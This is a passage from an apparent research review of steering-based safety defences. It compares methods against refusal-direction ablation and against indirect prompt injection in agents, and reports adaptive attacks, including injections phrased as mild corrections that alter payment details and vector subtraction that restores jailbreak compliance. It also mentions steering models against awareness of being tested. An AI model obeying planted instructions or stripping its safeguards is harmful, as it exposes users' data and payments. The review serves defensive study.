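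INSEP did less well on some models. On Mistral 7B, its harm score ranged from 0.231 to 0.373 depending on the attack, and its composite score of 0.629 was barely above ART's 0.614. On Phi-4, it refused about 22% of harmless prompts, roughly twice the undefended model's rate.

The comparison also favours INSEP in some ways. Its developers designed the benchmark and rebuilt three of the rival defences. INSEP trains against compliant openings, which most of the others don't. It still leads when that attack is left out, at 0.789 to ART's 0.540. The attackers computed their directions from the same public prompt collections that INSEP used in training, but with a different collection, harm on a small Llama model was still only 0.033.

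Poor tuning of the rival defences doesn't explain the gap either, at least on Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers trained INSEP and four rivals 100 times each, varying the settings. The best rival, a version of circuit breakers, scored 0.763, while INSEP scored 0.864 at its default settings.

### Why ReFAT's results conflict

Results for ReFAT differ between these two papers. Muhamed and colleagues found that it cut the success rate of standard ablation on Llama 3 8B from 85.1% to 4.4%. In the benchmark of Brugere and colleagues, however, models with ReFAT showed higher mean harm than undefended models.

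The two papers tested different models, and the eight in the benchmark do not include Llama 3 8B. ReFAT's performance also varies widely between models. When Muhamed and colleagues trained five other models with ReFAT, ablation's success rate ranged from 0% on Yi to 57.6% on Mistral.

They also used different versions of the defence. The Llama 3 result comes from a published ReFAT model. Brugere and colleagues found no public code, so they rebuilt the method from its description and used the same settings on every model. Their version may have failed to teach refusal properly. On Qwen2.5 7B, it raised harm after a compliant opening from 0.101 to 0.532, and adding training against such openings reduced that harm to 0.199.

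The attacks and scoring differed too. The decoy paper's standard attack edited the model more heavily, and its scoring counted a nonsensical answer as a failed attack. After one round of re-estimation, ReFAT's attack success was 3%, but its conversation quality had dropped from 7.37 to 2.46, so some of its apparent safety came from broken answers. Brugere and colleagues averaged over five attacks and chose edits partly for leaving the model intact, which makes harmful answers more likely to be usable. Their penalty for useless answers doesn't explain why ReFAT came near the bottom, because its answers to harmless prompts were almost always coherent and direct.

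The two papers' results are more similar for automated weight editing, against which ReFAT helped only a little. It lowered the attack's success rate from 88.7% to 85.3% in one paper and mean harm from 0.820 to 0.704 in the other.

Results for circuit breakers also conflict, even on a single model. On Llama 3 8B, Muhamed and colleagues found that standard ablation almost never succeeded against circuit breakers, while Truong found that the refusal score after ablation was slightly lower with circuit breakers than with no defence. A developer therefore can't assume that a published result will hold for another version of the defence or another form of the attack.

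### Attacks outside the benchmark

INSEP's high score comes from a benchmark that leaves out fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues ran one short test of it, fine-tuning a small Llama model on harmful data for 100 steps. Harm reached 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without a defence, and none of the other defences did much better. INSEP's developers treat fine-tuning as a separate threat, but an attacker with the weights can use either fine-tuning or ablation.

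Another gap concerns attackers who optimise a new direction on the defended model. Wollschläger and colleagues use gradient search to look for directions that control refusal, whether or not harmful and harmless prompts have different averages along them. INSEP removes the difference in averages, so it may leave such directions in place. Whether refusal has one dimension or several matters here because the search could find any direction that remains.

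One experiment suggests that a modest change to the attack can weaken the defence. Standard INSEP reduces the difference only at the last token of the prompt. When the attacker could also compute directions at nearby tokens, worst-case harm on a small Llama model rose to 0.328. Training INSEP on those tokens too lowered it to 0.133, but took more than three times as many training steps.

It would also be useful to test INSEP against repeated re-estimation of the refusal direction, which raised attack success against decoys from 0% to 65%. INSEP recomputes the direction throughout training, but it doesn't train the model to refuse after an attacker has removed several directions in turn. The decoy method came out after the benchmark's tests were finished, so no published experiment compares the two defences directly.

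## Steering as a deployed safeguard

A defence for released weights has to withstand an attacker who can keep editing the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers has an easier task, because its users can't remove the steering vector. But the company has to rely on the vector every day, and a vector that works well in an experiment may still lack most of what a safeguard needs.

### What a safeguard needs

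Researchers often steer a model to learn how it works. Their experiment succeeds if the vector changes behaviour in the expected way, even if it fails on many prompts or makes the model worse at arithmetic. An operator who wants protection from the same vector needs more:

1. **A named threat.** Nobody can test whether a vector "makes the model safer". An operator can test whether it stops instructions hidden in an email from making an agent send data to a stranger.
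2. **Adaptive testing.** BarrierSteer cut static attacks on Gemma to zero while an adaptive attack still succeeded about half the time.
3. **A known cost on ordinary use,** measured at the strength the operator will run.
4. **Monitoring for failure.** A vector gives no sign of whether it worked on a particular request, so the operator needs some other way to notice that attacks are getting through.
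5. **Control of the servers.** The hook has to run on every request, including after a software update or a change of model, and nobody outside the team should be able to replace the vector.

Steering is applied while a model runs, and *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods can also serve censors, rates such controls as easy to modify for anyone with access to the running system. Changing what a model learned in pre-training takes far more computing power and expertise. An operator can therefore correct a faulty steering vector within hours, but an intruder or a careless engineer can disable the safeguard just as fast.

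### What developers rely on

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a report from August 2026, groups developers' current practice under five headings: filtering pre-training data, post-training, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. Steering has no heading of its own. Developers combine these measures because each one fails sometimes. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts.

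Anthropic's documents show that it uses steering mainly to test models. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers steered the model along autoencoder features related to evaluations, as Hua describes in a forum post. This helps show whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports similar work. In one experiment, steering Mythos 5 against awareness of being graded changed how it communicated in coding tasks. If steering fails in such a test, the researchers get a misleading measurement, but users don't lose any protection.

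The same card originally also announced a safeguard for live use, under which Fable 5 would give less effective help with requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as designing the infrastructure to train them. Users would not be able to see the safeguard working. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the passage, which lists steering vectors among the possible methods, along with modified prompts and light fine-tuning.

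Researchers objected within hours of the release on 9 June 2026, especially to the secrecy. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, critics worried that the restrictions would hinder academic research. Two days later, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. The revised card describes a classifier that detects these requests. In Anthropic's apps, an older Claude model then answers, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. Developers using its API get a refusal with a stated reason by default.

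This is the closest thing to a deployed steering safeguard in these documents, but it wasn't meant to protect users. Anthropic's stated concern was that Claude would speed up other companies' AI development. The original wording mentioned steering only as an example of a method, so we can't tell from it whether a steering vector was ever applied while Claude was handling a customer's request. Other companies may steer deployed models without disclosing it.

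The episode also raises the problem of false alarms. When a classifier wrongly flags a harmless request, the user sees an error or a different model's name and can complain. If a hidden vector lowers the quality of the answer instead, the user sees no sign of the safeguard, so the company gets few reports from which to learn how often it acts on harmless requests.

### A direction for obeying planted instructions

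*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), a paper from Microsoft Azure, reports the most complete test of steering as a safeguard. Its threat model covers only indirect prompt injection, in which an agent obeys an instruction planted in something it reads.

Russinovich separates three cases:

- In a tool hijack, the agent makes a call that the attacker chose, such as emailing a private file to a stranger.
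- In parameter manipulation, the agent makes the call that the user wanted, but with a detail supplied by the attacker, such as a different account number in a payment.
- With delegated authority, the user has told the agent to follow whatever the document says. CounterSteer does not try to prevent these attacks, because obeying the document is arguably what the user asked for.

Russinovich built matched agent episodes to find a direction for obeying planted instructions, then compared episodes in which the model followed the instruction with those in which it resisted. The instructions claimed varying degrees of authority, from none to an explicit order to override earlier instructions. A plain difference in means could reflect the subject of the episodes instead of obedience. For instance, if the model followed most instructions in emails and few in web pages, the result would partly represent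 "email". Russinovich therefore first subtracted the average of each group of closely matched episodes to cancel differences between the groups.

Each candidate direction then went through a screening stage and a stricter causal stage. The screening stage tested whether separate parts of the data gave similar directions, and whether a direction could distinguish followed instructions from resisted ones at a level of authority left out of the fitting. The causal stage required that subtracting the direction make the model follow fewer injections and that adding it make the model follow more, without the model ceasing to act in either case.

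Adding the direction raised the rate of following injections from 13.5% to 55.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 62% to 83% on GLM-4.5-Air. Gemma-4-31B already followed every injection in this test, so only subtracting the direction could show an effect.

Some directions that looked like excellent detectors failed the causal stage. One separated attacks cleanly, but attack success was 29.9% with steering along it and 30.3% without. That direction probably reflected the model's decision without influencing it, much as a probe could detect the planted behaviours described earlier without controlling them.

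### Why the edit covers all tool output

CounterSteer subtracts the chosen direction d at every token of tool output, then restores the activation's original length:

h′ = ‖h‖ × (h − sd) ÷ ‖h − sd‖

The safeguard subtracts s times the direction d from each token's activation, where s is a fixed strength, then rescales the result to the activation's original length. Suppose d = (1, 0) and s = 3. If a token from a planted instruction has the activation (3, 4), which has length 5, subtraction gives (0, 4) and rescaling gives (0, 5), which has no component along d. The same steps move an ordinary token from (0, 5) to about (−2.6, 4.3), so the safeguard changes harmless text too.

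A fixed vector added to every prompt can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones when they differ only along that vector. CounterSteer avoids this problem because the serving software already tracks which tokens came from a tool. Text from a tool should normally provide information rather than instructions, so the defence can weaken commands throughout that text and leave the user's instructions alone. Because it doesn't need to identify which sentence is the attack, it has no detector for an attacker to fool.

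Restricting steering to tool output also limits its side effects. The hook runs only while the model reads its input, and the model answers a request with no tool output exactly as it would without steering. Processing time hardly changed, at 0.181 seconds with steering and 0.182 without. However, steering does not protect against an injection that the user pastes into the chat, because the pasted text is part of the user's message.

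### Results on static attacks

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks such as banking, and some tool results contain prompt injections. Russinovich tested five open models on the same 180 attacked episodes. The last column shows the steered model's performance on tasks without attacks, as a percentage of the unsteered model's.

| Model | Compromised, unsteered | Compromised, CounterSteer | Ordinary performance kept |
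|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

With steering, GPT-OSS-20B was still compromised only on tasks in which the user had delegated authority to the retrieved text. No attacks succeeded in the other 141 cases, compared with 39% without steering. On a harder set of open-ended tasks, steering reduced the model's compromise rate from 39.3% to 3.1%.

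The figures in the last column are less certain than they look. The benchmark has only 56 ordinary tasks, so each accounts for nearly two percentage points, and a model could score 100% despite a small loss in performance. GPT-OSS-20B's figure was 85.2% before Russinovich corrected for unusual dashes and spaces that the automatic checker had marked as errors. On the harder tasks, GLM-4.5-Air kept only 78.8% of its ordinary performance.

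Performance also fell further when the model had to reason about the steered text. With test questions placed inside tool output, GPT-OSS-20B did as well as before on grade-school maths, but lost 10.8 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 15.2 on following detailed instructions. In two of the trials, random vectors of the same size reduced performance on AgentDojo at least as much. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from disturbing the activations at all, and a more accurate direction wouldn't remove it.

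Whether this drop in completed tasks is acceptable depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks, 10 of which contain injections like those in the benchmark. At the GPT-OSS-20B rates, steering would prevent about 4 compromises, but the agent would fail about 55 ordinary tasks that it would otherwise have finished. Steering is worthwhile if a compromise means a stolen payment, but not if it only means a silly sentence in a summary.

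### Attackers who know the defence

Russinovich also tested attackers that adapt to CounterSteer. One automated attacker repeatedly rewrote each injection after seeing how the defended agent responded. After six rounds, it succeeded 67.3% of the time against unsteered GPT-OSS-20B and 17.5% with steering. The rates on Qwen3-30B were 73.0% and 18.8%. The starting texts already succeeded 14.7% of the time against steered GPT-OSS-20B, so six rounds of rewriting added less than three percentage points, though a longer search might add more.

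A stronger attacker, which had the exact vector and its strength and used the model's gradients to optimise text against the defended model, succeeded in 2 of 52 episodes. This addresses the earlier worry that steering has no equivalent of a cipher's key, because the defence mostly held with nothing kept secret. With so few episodes, though, the true rate could be from about 1% to 13%. On the unsteered model, the optimised text succeeded in 22 of 52 episodes and plain injections in 26, so the search may not have been very powerful.

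Another possible attack exploits the fixed strength of the subtraction. If an instruction's activations were longer, the same subtraction would change their direction less. Some attacks began to work again when an experiment artificially lengthened the activations by 25%, but the best text Russinovich found lengthened them by only about 1%.

The steered model was not compromised in any of the 2,052 episodes that replayed successful attacks from a public contest. Only 128 of those attacks worked on the unsteered model, so the fair comparison is 128 compromises without steering and 0 with it. Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.5-Air had no adaptive tests, so their low rates in the AgentDojo table should carry less weight.

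### Altered details in legitimate calls

CounterSteer did much worse against parameter manipulation. An automated search tried 24 wordings of an injection meant to change one detail of a legitimate call for each of 18 development samples. In the table, a sample counts as broken if any wording worked.

| Defence on GPT-OSS-20B | Samples broken | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 18 | 70.8% |
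| Spotlighting (marking tool output in the prompt) | 18 of 18 | 59.5% |
| CounterSteer | 13 of 18 | 30.3% |
| SecAlign (fine-tuning) | 1 of 18 | 0.2% |

SecAlign fine-tunes the model to prefer answers that ignore injections. Its training included the kinds of wording used in the search, so it might do somewhat worse against new wordings. Even so, the difference is large. For tool hijacks, the same kind of search succeeded against CounterSteer on only 3 of the 18 samples.

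The most successful injections were worded as mild corrections and claimed no authority. Steering reduced success by 65% to 79% for injections that claimed authority, but by only 34% for a bare instruction. CounterSteer weakens the signal that makes text read as a command, and a line that looks like an ordinary correction carries little of it.

Russinovich used probes to look for the point at which the model starts using the attacker's value. Probes on the injected text scored 0.527, barely above chance (0.5), while probes on the tokens where the model writes out the altered value scored 0.82 to 0.90. Between these two points, the model typically quotes the injected sentence in its reasoning and then adopts it. The hook edits only the tool output, so it misses the quoted copy.

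Steering the model's own output as well did not stop the attacks. Of 65 static cases, 4 succeeded with this addition and 5 without it, and the adaptive search still broke 11 of 18 samples. For agents that handle payments or other sensitive details, Russinovich recommends that the surrounding software check where each value came from and reject an account number that did not come from the user or a source the user named.

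### Capping along the Assistant Axis

Activation capping addresses a different threat, in which a model drifts out of its normal assistant persona. It keeps the activation's component along a direction called the Assistant Axis from falling below a set minimum. To find this direction, Lu and colleagues had models play 275 characters and averaged the activations for each one. They then subtracted the average over the characters from the average activation of the model answering as itself.

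The study tested capping on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, where it cut the rate of harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Without steering, the three models in the wider study gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time when a prompt told them to adopt a harmful persona, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the persona. At those starting rates, a 60% cut would still leave about 26% to 35% of attempts successful, so capping can't be the only defence against these jailbreaks.

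Scores did not fall on benchmarks of instruction-following, general knowledge, grade-school maths and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly raised them. Performance may have held up partly because ordinary tasks rarely trigger the edit. In simulated conversations, models stayed near their assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it when discussing their own consciousness or talking with emotionally vulnerable users.

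Those last conversations may suit capping better than jailbreaks do, because the user isn't trying to get around it. In one replayed conversation, Qwen encouraged a user's growing delusions without capping and answered more cautiously with it. In another, capped Llama recognised signs of suicidal distress that it had responded to with encouragement when uncapped. These are individual cases with the user's messages held fixed, and a real person might have replied differently to the safer answers.

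Lu and colleagues leave production use as an open problem. They tested no frontier models or reasoning models, and they doubt that a single linear direction captures the whole persona. They also suggest tracking the component along the axis to measure drift live. This would provide some of the monitoring that CounterSteer lacks, since a server could record each time the component falls below the floor and send the worst conversations for review.

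### Training the model to keep its activations consistent

A developer who can train the model may be able to get a similar effect without a hook. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, used pairs of prompts, each with a plain request and a disguised version. They trained the model so that its activations on the disguised version match the original model's activations on the plain one:

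loss = Σ ‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖²

The sum runs over all layers and the last few tokens that both prompts share, typically about six formatting tokens just before the answer. If a plain harmful request gives (5, 1) there and the disguised one gives (2, 1), the loss is 9, and training pushes the disguised request's values towards the plain one's. The model should then refuse the disguised request as it would the plain one. A similar term on harmless prompts limits unwanted changes.

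The method needed only about 100 pairs per model for jailbreaks. On four of five reasoning models, it cut static jailbreak success to 4% or less. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended one. These attackers succeeded nearly every time on the undefended models, but almost never on three of the defended ones. MMLU scores fell by a few points.

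Results against prompt injection were weaker, and again show that static tests can mislead. On GPT-OSS-20B, 4.4% of one set of static attacks succeeded after training on the model's written answers, compared with 29.6% after training on activations. The order reversed under the adaptive attack, which succeeded 57.4% of the time after training on written answers and 37.0% after training on activations. Neither method was robust on a small Gemma 4 model. All of these tests used single answers, so the results can't be compared directly with CounterSteer's results on agents.

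The training produced something close to a steering vector. Shah and colleagues averaged the difference between the trained and original models' activations and added it to the activations of the original Qwen3-8B. At the highest strength, the model refused almost all jailbreaks, but it also refused about 21% of harmless prompts. At moderate strengths, it refused few harmless prompts but also fewer jailbreaks. The vector therefore captures much of what the model learned, but the trained model seems to apply it more selectively.

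Subtracting the same vector from the trained model made it comply again with most jailbreaks. Anyone with the model's weights can do this, so the method, like steering itself, is limited to hosted models. Shah and colleagues did not test attackers with access to gradients, and they don't know whether the protection survives further fine-tuning.

### Classifiers and probes

Most hosted services already run classifiers that scan a model's input or output and block text they classify as dangerous. Probes do a similar check on the model's activations. Neither changes the model's answer unless it raises an alarm, so an operator can test a new one on real traffic without affecting users. Each alarm also leaves a record the operator can review.

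Like conditional steering, they miss attacks that stay below the threshold, and lowering the threshold makes them block harmless text more often. Russinovich compared CounterSteer with several such defences on GPT-OSS-20B. The figures come from separate runs, so CounterSteer's differ slightly from those given earlier.

| Defence | Compromised | Ordinary performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% |
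| PromptGuard-2 (text classifier) | 20.5% | 100% |
| PIGuard (text classifier) | 1.1% | 58.2% |
| AGRI (probe that prompts extra reasoning) | 6.2% | 78.0% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% |

PIGuard stopped nearly every attack but also removed so much harmless tool output that the agent failed many ordinary tasks. PromptGuard-2 did not hurt performance on ordinary tasks, but when it caught an attack it deleted the whole message, including data that the user needed. It scored 0.311 on completing the user's task under attack, compared with 0.551 for no defence and 0.716 for CounterSteer. PromptGuard-2 gave almost no protection against the attacker that kept rewriting its injections.

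AGRI uses a probe to detect an injection, then adds text to the model's reasoning meant to make it more careful. Against the adaptive attacker it did slightly better than CounterSteer, at 14.3% to 17.5%. In many of its failures, the probe detected the injection and AGRI added the warning, but the model followed the injection anyway. Stopping the agent when the probe fired would have prevented those attacks, but it would also have interrupted more legitimate work.

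The comparison is limited because Russinovich designed CounterSteer, chose the tests and rebuilt AGRI from its published description. AGRI's developers might have got better results. The ranking also changed with the model. PIGuard was the better defence on Llama-3.1-8B, which could complete only about a quarter of the ordinary tasks, so there were few useful results for PIGuard to spoil.

For harmful requests, as opposed to injections, a classifier has an advantage over steering because it checks the finished answer. It can therefore catch a jailbreak that worked through a direction nobody had thought to steer.

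### Steering as one layer of several

The case for steering is strongest for a hosted agent that reads untrusted documents. The operator controls the servers and knows which tokens to edit. The threat is specific, the steering hook adds no noticeable delay, and an attacker who knew everything about the vector still mostly failed. CounterSteer also needs no retraining, and one person took it from fitting to final tests on Llama-3.1-8B in a day. This matters most to companies that serve open models they did not build, since they can add a hook without changing the weights.

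A second layer is most useful if it fails on different attacks from the first. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of attacks and steering misses 8%. If the failures are unrelated, only 1.6% of attacks get past both. If the classifier misses every attack that steering misses, 8% get through, the same as with steering alone. Attacks that alter details in legitimate calls are likely to get past both, because a mild correction contains little for either a classifier or a vector to recognise. An operator can learn how much the failures overlap only by attacking the complete system. Russinovich recommends checking where values came from, but did not test CounterSteer combined with those checks.

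Sceptics can argue that a developer with full control of its servers usually has better options. It can train the model with a method such as SecAlign, which handled altered details far better than CounterSteer with a similar loss in ordinary performance. It can also run classifiers, which leave records and affect only the requests they flag. CounterSteer edits every piece of tool output to stop a few attacks, and it doesn't alert the operator when one succeeds. Neither the steering vector nor its strength carries over to a new model, so each model needs its own vector and tests.

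Braun (2026) found in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering works on average, but its effect varies from one input to the next and is unreliable for many behaviours. A vector meant for one purpose can also weaken refusal, so the operator has to repeat its jailbreak tests with each new vector switched on. Nearly all the published results come from open models much smaller than those the largest companies serve. Those companies already steer their own models before release, so they could run the same tests on them.
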